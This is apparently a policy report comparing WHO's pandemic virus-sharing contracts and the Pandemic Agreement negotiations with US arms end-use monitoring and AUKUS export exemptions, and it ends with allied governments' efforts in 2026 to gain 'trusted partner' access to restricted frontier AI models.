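Indonesia claimed sovereignty over viruses found on its territory and cited the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognises countries' rights over their genetic resources. More narrowly, it cited WHO's 2005 guidance, under which the network's laboratories were supposed to get the originating country's permission before passing samples to anyone outside. Critics replied that without fresh samples nobody could tell whether H5N1 was becoming more contagious or resistant to drugs, which put Indonesians at risk along with everyone else. Withholding samples was dangerous, but Indonesia had a fair complaint, and a polite request would probably have achieved much less.

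Governments were still negotiating when the H1N1 swine flu pandemic began in 2009. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance, and donated doses mostly reached poorer countries after the worst had passed. In May 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. The People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health campaigners, points out that the Framework covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, not seasonal flu or any other pathogen. The Framework is a resolution rather than a treaty, so a government that stopped sending samples would break only a political promise. The legal duties are in two standard contracts.

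### Laboratories inside the network

The first contract, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1), governs transfers between laboratories in the network. Laboratories accept its terms by joining and normally don't have to sign it. Under the text WHO published in 2011, a laboratory that sends a virus agrees in advance that others in the network may use it and pass it on, including to outside companies that have signed the second contract. The sender therefore gives up the case-by-case permission that Indonesia had relied on.

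In return, the laboratory that receives the virus has to seek out scientists from the originating laboratory, include them in its research and in writing papers, and credit their work. Neither laboratory should seek patents on the material. If the two laboratories have a dispute, WHO's director-general can recommend a solution but cannot impose one. A laboratory that leaves the network still has to meet the obligations it took on as a member.

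### What a vaccine maker promises

The second contract, SMTA 2, is between WHO and any company, university or other body outside the network that receives a virus. Under WHO's model text, a manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments:

1. Donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO in real time, as it produces the vaccine.
2. Reserve at least 10 per cent of that production for WHO at affordable prices.
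3. Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine.
4. Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices.
5. License its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties.
6. Grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers, or to WHO, which can pass them on.

WHO can negotiate the two vaccine percentages between 5 and 20. For antivirals, the model agreement has an X for the parties to fill in instead of a figure. The vaccine percentages apply to production in "real time", so a manufacturer that owes 10 per cent of each month's output can't fill every rich customer's order first and send WHO its share a year later.

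A vaccine maker could choose the two licensing options without promising any doses. In practice, contracts with vaccine makers generally combine donated and reserved doses, according to Knowledge Ecology International (2023), a non-profit that works on access to medicines. Companies that make other products, such as test kits, must choose one commitment from a separate list, which includes donating kits and training laboratories in developing countries, while universities only have to consider contributing.

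The model text is much less specific about what WHO owes. It leaves the provider's obligations, liability and termination for the parties to agree, so a manufacturer that wants a firm claim against WHO has to negotiate one. But the manufacturer receives the virus up front and owes vaccine only if a pandemic comes.

The country that supplied the virus is not a party to this contract. WHO is supposed to distribute vaccines according to risk and need, so sending the strain did not entitle Indonesia to extra doses. This is sensible, because the country where a virus first appears may not be the one where it does the most harm. But the supplying country has to trust WHO to collect what the manufacturers owe.

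Manufacturers that use the network also make a yearly payment, the partnership contribution. The Framework sets the total with a simple formula:

total yearly contribution = 50 per cent of the network's yearly running costs

Those costs were about $56.5 million in 2010, so WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the total as $28 million. Companies with larger influenza sales generally pay more. The money helps countries prepare for a pandemic, supports the response to one, and pays for the staff who run the Framework. A company may owe the contribution even if it has never received a bird flu virus, because it also uses the network to make seasonal vaccines.

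### How the duties follow a virus

A virus may pass through several hands before anyone makes a vaccine from it. The contracts would apply to one from a sick poultry worker in Vietnam as follows:

1. The national influenza laboratory in Hanoi identifies the virus and sends it to a WHO centre in Melbourne. Both have accepted SMTA 1, and they record the shipment in a public online register.
2. The Melbourne centre prepares a safer version for vaccine production. A manufacturer in India asks for it and has to sign SMTA 2 with WHO.
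3. The manufacturer wants a university to run some tests. It may pass the virus on only if the university has its own agreement with WHO, and it must report the transfer.

WHO contracts directly with the university instead of using a flow-down clause. Anthropic does the same with customers who get Claude through a cloud company. WHO can then enforce the terms without relying on the manufacturer, which may not want to sue a research partner. In exceptional circumstances, the director-general can waive the rule on prior signature, but still has to ask the new recipient to sign.

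The register shows where a virus went, but not what the recipient did with it. Recipients may also get a virus before they have signed an agreement. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that each shipment comes with a notice that recipients must sign one in exchange for using the material, so a company that ignored the notice would already have the virus.

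Manufacturers could once avoid signing a contract by hiring a laboratory to work with the virus and receiving only the results. In 2019 WHO's members amended a footnote in SMTA 2 so that a manufacturer must also sign if it has a laboratory use the virus on its behalf to bring a product to market, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2022).

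### Contracts signed and doses promised

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed SMTA 2 contracts and $350 million in partnership contributions. The contracts have secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to 5 million courses of antivirals and, by December 2025, 250,000 diagnostic kits. An undated breakdown on WHO's contracts page lists 15 agreements with makers of vaccines and antivirals, two with makers of diagnostics and 76 with academic and research institutions. Twenty-nine of the academic and research institutions offered something in return, usually training, although they did not have to.

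The money is the best-tested part of the exchange. The $350 million contributed equals twelve and a half years of full contributions at $28 million a year, so most companies have evidently paid, even though a resolution between governments cannot legally oblige them to. WHO has used the money to support 86 countries, for example with laboratories and the regulation of medicines.

The vaccine promises are harder to value. If factories made 4 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, 11 per cent would be 440 million, or about one dose for every nineteen people in the world. WHO says its contracts secure roughly four times as much vaccine as was available in the 2009 pandemic. That must mean the doses WHO had to distribute, since total production was much larger. Somebody would also have to pay for the reserved doses.

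No company has had to deliver a dose under these contracts, because there has been no influenza pandemic since the Framework began and COVID-19 was outside its scope. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the Framework the only functioning global system of its kind. That description fits its contracts and funding, but nobody knows whether the Framework would deliver vaccines on time.

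The contract may be hard to enforce in a pandemic. Once a pandemic begins, every hospital with infected patients has the virus, so WHO can no longer put pressure on a manufacturer by withholding it. The contract provides for binding arbitration, but that could easily outlast the first wave. The government of the country where the vaccine is made is not bound by the contract and could also forbid exports. India did much the same with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021, when infections surged at home, although an international scheme for poorer countries depended on Indian supplies.

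On the other hand, WHO no longer has to start from nothing during an emergency, as it did in 2009. The manufacturers know their percentages in advance, and WHO reviews each contract at least every four years to check that it would still work. Manufacturers will also need the network's help with next year's seasonal vaccine, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with WHO.

### A sequence needs no signature

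A laboratory ships a virus in cold packaging and records the shipment. It can also publish the virus's genetic sequence, the order of the chemical letters in its genes, as a computer file, which is small because an influenza virus has only about 13,500 letters. A company can use the sequence to order synthetic copies of the genes and develop a vaccine without receiving the virus. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine this way in January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the sequence.

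The Framework encourages laboratories to publish sequences quickly, but SMTA 2 covers only physical material, such as patient samples, viruses and genetic material extracted from them. Anyone can download a sequence from an open database without signing a contract with WHO. GISAID, a database that many influenza laboratories use, requires users to register and credit the laboratories that supplied the data, but not to provide vaccines.

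Under the model text, a company that has signed and chosen to donate vaccine owes a share of its pandemic vaccine production, with no exception for vaccine it designed from a downloaded sequence. The gap remains for companies that have never needed a physical virus and so never had to sign. Their number is likely to grow as newer methods replace growing vaccine viruses in hens' eggs.

Requiring a signature for every download would close the gap but could slow down everyone else who uses the data. For example, a doctor in Lagos who will never have a vaccine to donate needs the sequences the same afternoon to compare her patient's virus with last month's cases in Cairo.

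### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

During the COVID-19 pandemic, poorer countries again waited for vaccines while richer ones bought most of the early supply. In May 2025, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend the exchange to other dangerous pathogens and to sequence data. They left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS), which they have not finished. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, explains that the agreement opens for signature only after members adopt the annex. No country has therefore been able to sign it.

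The agreement already sets the main percentages. In a pandemic emergency, each "participating manufacturer" would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. These terms appear in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. Knowledge Ecology International noted that a 2023 draft had made the 20 per cent only one of several options, so the terms have since improved for developing countries. But the annex still has to define "participating manufacturer", and if companies can decline to participate, those that do would owe nothing.

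Negotiators missed their first deadline in May 2026 and got another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two proposals they discussed in July. Under the African countries' "federated" model, the countries that supply samples and raw data would keep control of them, and users would get access through national and regional institutions. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, a manufacturer would need two agreements, one with a country or regional hub for the data and one with WHO for the benefits. The European Union's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

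In December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, submitted draft standard contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that most regional groups supported such contracts when talks resumed in September 2026. The EU's chief negotiator had criticised this as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, answered: "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to."

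Cullinan reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts, but Buder writes that both models include binding contracts. The disagreement seems to be about how much to settle in advance. Developing countries want the annex to contain the full contracts, while the alternative is for it to set minimum terms and for WHO to negotiate the rest with each company. The EU and other rich countries warn that strict duties from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and drive users to get pathogens elsewhere. The influenza contracts already address part of this concern, since a university signs one but does not have to donate anything. They also support the developing countries' case for settling terms early, because WHO would have little time to bargain with each company once people were dying.

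Both models would give each sample a permanent identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it. This would help investigators trace a vaccine back to the laboratory that found the virus. Buder notes that an identifier creates no legal duty by itself, and a company could still work from an unlabelled copy of the sequence. It would be simpler to make manufacturers sign agreements before a pandemic that oblige them to give a share of whatever they produce, wherever they got the sequence.

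The two sides also disagree about when each duty begins. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, that many countries, especially rich ones, want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The EU fears that a government might otherwise keep quiet about a virus because it posed no immediate risk. Other countries want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in remote wildlife may never have infected anyone.

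Some rich countries also wanted access to pathogens that cause smaller emergencies, without promising vaccines or medicines during them. A delegate from a developing country told Third World Network that they could not accept a duty to share without benefits at that stage. Indonesia made the same argument in 2007, and it is a strong one. An outbreak that kills thousands of people in two countries may never become a pandemic, but those countries would still have handed over samples and would still need medicine.

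Manufacturers would rather make their own commitments. *Pandemic preparedness*, from the international drug industry association IFPMA, acknowledges serious gaps and delays in access during COVID-19 and points to the industry's 2022 Berlin Declaration, in which companies offered to reserve part of their production for priority groups in poorer countries. The industry has also argued that companies need pathogens and sequences immediately, without first agreeing on what they owe in return. A contract signed years earlier would address that concern just as well as a voluntary promise, and WHO could enforce the contract.

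The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, has left WHO. American companies could still take part by signing contracts with WHO directly, as recipients of influenza viruses do. But WHO would have less influence if the US government stopped them from exporting vaccine.

The most recent round of talks ended on 13 November. Negotiators reported "significant progress" on both access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), but did not agree on a final text. In September they had removed a note about excluding influenza from the annex, so it is unclear how the new system would fit with the existing Framework. They plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and hope to have the annex ready for WHO's annual assembly in May. If the assembly adopts it, countries can begin to sign the agreement,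 which will take effect after 60 of them ratify it.

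## Arms transfers and checks on how they are used

The duties that come with American weapons are tested every day, sometimes during a war, whereas WHO's vaccine contracts have not yet been tested in a pandemic. American arms transfers reached a record $117.9 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, according to *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Auditors regularly publish findings on how well recipients keep their promises and how well American officials check.

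### What the recipient promises

A government that buys weapons through the Pentagon signs a letter of offer and acceptance. Governments that receive weapons as aid often also need a general agreement under section 505 of the Foreign Assistance Act. The recipient promises to use the weapons only for agreed purposes, to give them substantially the same protection as the United States would, and to let American officials observe how it uses them. It may not pass them to anyone else, even a repair shop, without written American consent. A 2007 memo from the Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency, *Standard Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Note for End-Use Monitoring (EUM)*, required every letter of offer to include a clause on monitoring.

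The promise about what the arms will be used for is the vaguest. If the agreement names no purposes, those listed in American law apply, including internal security and legitimate self-defence. A government that uses an American helicopter to break up a strike, for example, will probably call that internal security.

If a recipient substantially violates the terms, the president or Congress can make it ineligible for further transfers. It stays ineligible until the president finds that the violation has stopped and accepts the recipient's assurances that it won't happen again. The president can continue some sales by certifying that stopping them would seriously harm American security, unless Congress overrules the certification. The recipient gets the weapons in return for its promises, but the United States keeps the right to suspend or cancel a sale when its national interest requires.

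### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry program monitors weapons the US government supplies to other governments. Military officers at American embassies do most of the checking. They must make at least one routine check each quarter, however many weapons the country has, and usually do so while visiting a base for another reason. These visits sometimes reveal problems. GAO describes an officer who noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the recipient's army had moved them to an unauthorised unit.

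Enhanced monitoring applies to 21 types of item that contain sensitive technology or would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles and night-vision devices. Once a year, officers inspect the recipient's storage site and count the items by serial number. One officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

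The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons and parts that companies sell abroad under licence. Officials may check a sale before granting the licence, before the goods leave or after they arrive. They find out whether the buyer exists, ordered the goods, received them and stores them safely.

A check often starts with a name on the department's watch list of about 295,000 people and organisations. In the 2025 fiscal year, the department reviewed 173,514 matches between that list and licence applications. It began checks on just over 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Of the roughly 350 cases it closed that year, 27 per cent were unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before.

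A check can be unfavourable without proving smuggling. The most common reason in 2025 was that somebody refused to cooperate (55 cases, up from 32). In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign company existed. Three years earlier, 67 of 226 checks were unfavourable, but officials documented no diversion and only three unauthorised transfers, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End Use Monitoring Report*.

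The rate is also a poor guide to arms exports in general, because officials look for suspicious cases instead of choosing at random. Regional rates are even less reliable. Half the checks closed in South and Central Asia were unfavourable, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of new checks, or about 16, so a few cases could change the rate substantially.

Blue Lantern has one advantage over a visit to an army's warehouse because officials can check a buyer before the goods ship. If the buyer won't answer questions, they can refuse the licence. The State Department can also remove a company from a licence, add it to the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office.

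### Counting missiles during a war

Enhanced monitoring depends on officers being able to reach the warehouses where weapons are stored. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and the American embassy in Kyiv closed, just as thousands of missiles began to arrive. American officers made no inventories until July, when they started counting some items at transit points outside Ukraine. They resumed limited counts inside the country by October.

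The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in closely monitored items in Ukraine on 2 June 2023. An item counts as overdue if nobody has recorded it within 90 days of its entry in the database, or within a year of the last inventory. The missing records didn't mean that anyone had stolen the weapons, and Federal Times' *Pentagon fell short in tracking $1 billion in Ukraine aid, IG finds* (2024) notes that the inspector general had not set out to assess misuse or diversion.

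Some of the reasons had little to do with the fighting. The American armed services often failed to send serial numbers ahead of a shipment, so the database did not list items already on their way. In May 2023, officials responsible for one type of air-to-air missile did not know that a rule from the previous December required them to send the numbers in advance. The transit points in Poland were short of staff, and the agency that ran the database was slow to enter the inventories it received.

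By the end of May 2024 the value of monitored items had risen to $2.61 billion, but the overdue share had fallen from 60 to 12 per cent, and the overdue items were worth $200 million. DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes much of the improvement to Ukraine's army, which had begun to send quarterly lists by serial number. The lists showed that many "missing" missiles from 2022 were no longer on hand, and the auditors thought soldiers had probably fired them before anyone kept such records. This is plausible, but nobody can now confirm it for each missile.

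Self-reporting also produced mistakes. Ukraine had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, and later found that it still had them. The quarterly lists exposed these errors, which is reassuring, but an inspector relying on the original reports would have stopped looking for those weapons.

Items that came from other countries were harder to track. The State Department has to approve such a transfer, but it had no agreement with the Pentagon about who would then notify the embassy officers in the sending and receiving countries. As a result, 30 per cent of the monitored items that reached Ukraine this way had no inventory data. This could happen even when the transfer had been requested and approved as required.

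In its report on April to June 2026, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) writes that the US military says it has found no credible evidence of illicit diversion or misuse in Ukraine. That finding depends heavily on Ukraine's own reports. The military does not count weapons that Russia captures in battle as diverted, and security rules keep some American monitors away from the front, where a weapon is most likely to disappear.

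Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports that by November 2024 the Pentagon had records for 44 per cent of closely monitored items in Israel, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. Dayton Daily News describes the 44 per cent more narrowly, as a share of the items available for inspection. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Ukraine was also at war, but its records improved once its army agreed to do much of the counting.

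### Where a weapon is and how it is used

Even a perfect inventory would show only that the recipient still has the weapon. In August 2018, Guatemala's government sent armed jeeps to the offices of a United Nations-backed anti-corruption commission and past the American embassy. The United States had provided the jeeps for work such as border security. Someone checking serial numbers would have found nothing wrong, because the jeeps were still in Guatemala and still belonged to its security forces. Similarly, an inspector who only counts AI chips would not discover that their owner had rented them to the wrong customer.

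GAO examined that kind of misuse in 2022 and concluded that the Pentagon had not designed its monitoring to detect it. Since 1996 the law has required, as far as practicable, reasonable assurance about how recipients use their weapons. In September 2024 the Pentagon was still arranging a study of whether its monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, could provide it. Officials often learn about misuse from outside the programme. GAO found that the news or social media was the source for 12 of the potential violations on the Pentagon's list.

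Even in a closely watched war, it is difficult to link a particular weapon to a particular act. In May 2024 the State Department told Congress it was reasonable to assess that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with good practice for protecting civilians. But it said it lacked the information to verify whether Israel had used those weapons in specific incidents. Israel had that information but had not fully shared it.

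Detecting a violation achieves little if nobody follows it up. By February 2025 the Pentagon's list contained 158 incidents. For 76 of them, it didn't include the status or findings of the State Department's investigation, and 23 of the 53 open cases were more than three years old. In one case, an adversary had reportedly obtained an American anti-tank missile. The list included the missile's serial number and marked the case closed, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it.

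The State Department has reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It had no written procedure for distinguishing minor incidents from serious ones, and it could not show that it had assessed most of the incidents. Many of those it did not report may have been too minor to bring to Congress, such as a storeroom door with the wrong lock. GAO made six recommendations, including deadlines for investigations and proper records of their findings, and the department accepted all of them.

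Officials also have reasons not to pursue possible violations. A defence official told GAO that embassy officers might not report badly secured night-vision devices for fear of damaging relations with the host government. GAO selected 12 incidents for close study and found that the United States had approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the countries involved while the investigations were open. A country shouldn't lose its supplies because of an unproven allegation, but a buyer that can still get new sales approved during an investigation has little reason to fear the result.

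Vague terms can also keep a recipient from being found in violation. The Pentagon suspected one country of using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the letter of offer had not clearly limited how the aircraft could be used. By contrast, the department could confirm that another country had moved American fighter jets to bases the United States had not approved, since an approved base is easy to define.

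All of this concerns transfers between governments. John Lindsay-Poland, head of the campaign group Stop US Arms to Mexico, complained to The Intercept (2025) that GAO had left out commercial sales, which he said make up the bulk of American arms exports. Blue Lantern covers commercial sales with a few hundred checks a year.

### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey received the heaviest penalty in recent years, although it had not misused any American weapon. It joined the programme to develop the F-35 stealth fighter in 2002 and planned to buy 100 of the jets. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts. In December 2017 Turkey signed a contract with Russia for the S-400, an air defence system built to shoot down aircraft like the F-35.

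The United States objected that an S-400 radar in Turkey could track F-35s every day as they took off and landed, collecting data on how to detect them, and that Russian technicians might get hold of that data. Turkey answered that it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's systems, and it proposed a joint technical group to study the risk. Turkish officials also pointed out that F-35s already flew near Russian radars elsewhere in the region. Turkey had wanted American Patriot missiles but could not get them on terms it liked, particularly on price and technology sharing.

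That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because an occasional flight past a distant radar reveals much less than years of flights from a known airfield. Inspectors could not have fixed the problem, because the data might leak through a radar that Turkey owned and was entitled to use.

The United States stopped sending F-35 equipment to Turkey in April 2019 to press it to give up the S-400, and in June set a deadline of 31 July. The first parts arrived from Russia on 12 July, and five days later the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 programme. Turkey test-fired the S-400 in October 2020. That December the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's defence procurement agency, including a ban on new export licences.

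The break cost both countries money. Turkey had put about $1.4 billion into the programme and did not get its jets. The Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would also lose more than $9 billion of future work, and that moving the work elsewhere would cost the United States $500 million to $600 million. American manufacturers kept using some Turkish parts for years because they could not replace every supplier at once. The US Air Force bought eight of the jets meant for Turkey.

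The penalty protected the F-35 but did not make Turkey give up its S-400s. Turkey later turned to other fighters. Washington approved a deal for American F-16s in January 2024, and Turkey ordered 20 British-made Typhoons in October 2025.

A 2019 law bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey unless the administration certifies that Turkey no longer has the Russian S-400 and has given credible assurances that it will not take it back. President Trump suggested in September 2025 that he might let Turkey buy the jets. In December his ambassador in Ankara, Tom Barrack, said talks were going on but that Turkey could not operate or possess the S-400 if it wanted to return to the F-35 program. At the end of 2025 Turkey still had the S-400 and had not received any F-35s.

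Unlike Anthropic in June 2026, Turkey had months of warning and knows what would end the ban. But the F-35 partners had not written down in advance that none of them would buy Russian air defences. If they had agreed to that term at the start, Turkey could have weighed it before investing.

### What Australia and Britain changed

Australia and Britain wanted fewer checks on their arms trade with the United States. In 2021 the three countries formed AUKUS, a security partnership best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Engineers on a joint project could wait months for a licence to share a drawing, even when everyone involved worked for an ally.

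Crowell & Moring's *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* describes the two conditions Congress set for Australia and the United Kingdom to qualify. Each country needed export controls comparable to America's and a comparable exemption for transfers to the United States. The State Department certified in August 2024 that both countries had met these conditions.

Australia had to change more. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act of 2024 created three offences, punishable by up to ten years in prison: giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside Australia without a permit, passing certain Australian goods or technology from one foreign country to another, and providing certain military services to foreigners. American law already controlled much the same conduct. Britain relied more on laws it already had, including its National Security Act of 2023, which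 punishes people who disclose protected information for a foreign power. Britain then issued an open licence for its AUKUS partners, which Sidley's *US State Department Publishes DDTC Rule* (2024) describes as a response to the American and Australian exemptions.

In return, the United States dropped the licence requirement for most military goods, services and technical data moving among the three countries. The exemption took effect on 1 September 2024, and the State Department issued a final version on 30 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Control Exemptions Facilitate US Defense and Sensitive Technology Trade with Australia*. The Australian government said the change would mean that more than 70 per cent of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed a licence under the same rules would no longer need one.

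Some checks remain. Australian and British companies must get onto a list of authorised users, and everyone has to keep records. The most sensitive technology is on a separate list and still needs a licence, though the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) provides for faster decisions in some of these cases. A British company that wants to send an American part to Brazil, for example, still needs the US government's permission.

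The exchange is more reciprocal than most American arms deals because each country removed barriers for the others. Still, only the United States decided whether its partners' laws were good enough, and Australia did not have to certify that American law was comparable to its own.

Critics in Australia thought the country was conceding too much. Bill Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, argued that it was giving up control over its own technology. Scientists worried that an ordinary conversation with a foreign colleague could become a crime. The government responded with exceptions for fundamental research and for citizens of 25 friendly countries, but a laboratory that works on controlled technology may still need a permit if it has a Chinese or Indian doctoral student.

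### Checking each transfer or trusting a partner's law

Under Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern, American officials must track individual items and sales. Under the AUKUS exemption, the partner's police and courts do much of that work. Suppose an engineer in Adelaide gives drawings of an American sonar to a visitor from a third country. Under the older method, the State Department would have to discover a licence breach on the other side of the world. Under the exemption, she may also have broken Australian law, and Australian investigators can search her office, question her colleagues and bring her to court.

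The exemption saves a great deal of paperwork and puts the duty on people who might never read an American licence. It also leaves the supplying country less informed, because a licence application tells officials about a transfer before it happens, while under an exemption they may find out only from records or a scandal. Countries with comparable laws may also enforce them differently. It would be easier to judge how well the exemption works if each government published how many suspected breaches it had investigated and how many it had taken to court.

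Trust also works with only a few partners. Australia and Britain have shared secrets with the United States for generations, and their courts and police are independent. A government that wants to misuse its own weapons is unlikely to prosecute itself, so comparable laws offer little protection against misuse by the state. With such a recipient, the supplier needs inspectors and clear limits on use, and may have to refuse some sales.

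The United States can withdraw an exemption from its arms export licensing rules. It had long let many military goods go to Canada without a licence, but in 1999 it sharply narrowed that exemption after finding that some of the goods had gone on to countries such as Iran. Canada then changed its law and began to register and vet the companies that handle such goods, and in 2001 the United States restored much of the exemption.

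## Access for allied states through trusted partner schemes

After the US order of June 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two strongest models, several governments asked for an exemption as "trusted partners", meaning states or companies cleared to use a model that others cannot yet use. Allies that want early use of an American AI model have no written list of conditions to meet. The AUKUS exemption, by contrast, came with two written conditions, so Australia and Britain knew which laws they needed.

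### The talks at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that delegates discussed the idea with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Its sources were three unnamed diplomats. One said the partners could be countries or companies, and another said no statement was expected.

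Allied representatives raised the scheme with Lutnick but reached no agreement, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. They argued that better models would help allies defend their networks against rivals, above all China. The accounts do not identify who thought of the scheme. President Emmanuel Macron of France was its most visible supporter. On 17 June he led talks on trusted partners with G7 leaders and technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

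The official commitments were much more modest. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes the leaders' agreement to share data and evaluations and to work on common standards for assessing AI models. The leaders also asked a G7 group of cyber experts to improve information sharing, and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. None of these commitments gives anyone access to a model. Macron, speaking only for himself, said he expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks.

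Reports of the conditions were even vaguer. Al Majalla's commentary *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* says that partners would have to accept terms of use and oversight that suited the United States, but does not list any.

Whether the partners are companies or states affects who vets users and who answers for them. If a French bank is the partner, American officials can vet the bank, and the bank answers for its own staff. If France is the partner, the French government would presumably choose which banks and hospitals get the model, and would have to answer for all of them. If a hospital in Lyon let a contractor share its login and a criminal used it, the US government could suspend the hospital or every user in France. The French government would want to know in advance which to expect.

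### The White House list

The first organisations to benefit were American. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) used that term for the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put their number at more than 100. The release did not give access to the governments that had asked for it at Evian.

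*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), written in early July before the summit in Ankara, reported that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks. European governments were tired of waiting, but Stanciuc expected them to argue about it in private rather than in the formal sessions.

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was also deciding which companies got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, the developers had chosen their own partners for Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House said that participation was "voluntary" (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

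Both accounts could be true. A developer may be free to stay out of the scheme, but if it joins, the White House may decide which partners get in. Anthropic's joint reviews with the government for its highest tier of cyber access give CNBC's account some support, but they don't show who makes the final decision when Anthropic and the government disagree.

By September, a place on the White House's list was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, which also described widespread confusion about the programme. Anthropic and OpenAI publish what an applicant must show, but a Danish shipping company seeking White House clearance would not know what evidence to send or whether its government's support would help.

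### Europe's long wait for Mythos

The European Union began negotiating for access before Evian, with different results from different developers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, according to *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, a summary on the news aggregator Ground News.

The EU waited much longer for an offer of access to Mythos. Commission officials met Anthropic four or five times after it announced the model in April, and in late May they flew to San Francisco to press their case. Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. According to The Next Web, an ENISA spokesperson said that "the conditions are still being agreed".

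One known condition was that the EU had to set up a secure way to use the model before access could begin, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described talks about a framework for secure access. Other organisations that joined Glasswing in June also had to meet security requirements first.

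The US order came during these talks. ENISA was due to meet Anthropic on 18 June, in a meeting arranged before the order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after Washington eased the restrictions.

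On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model and nine days after it launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. By then OpenAI had also given ENISA access to two models. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (AFP, 2026) identifies the other as GPT-6 Astra.

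The June order had named only Anthropic's models, which may explain part of the difference. The EU could also use OpenAI's models while it waited, and having a second supplier usually strengthens a buyer's bargaining position with the first.

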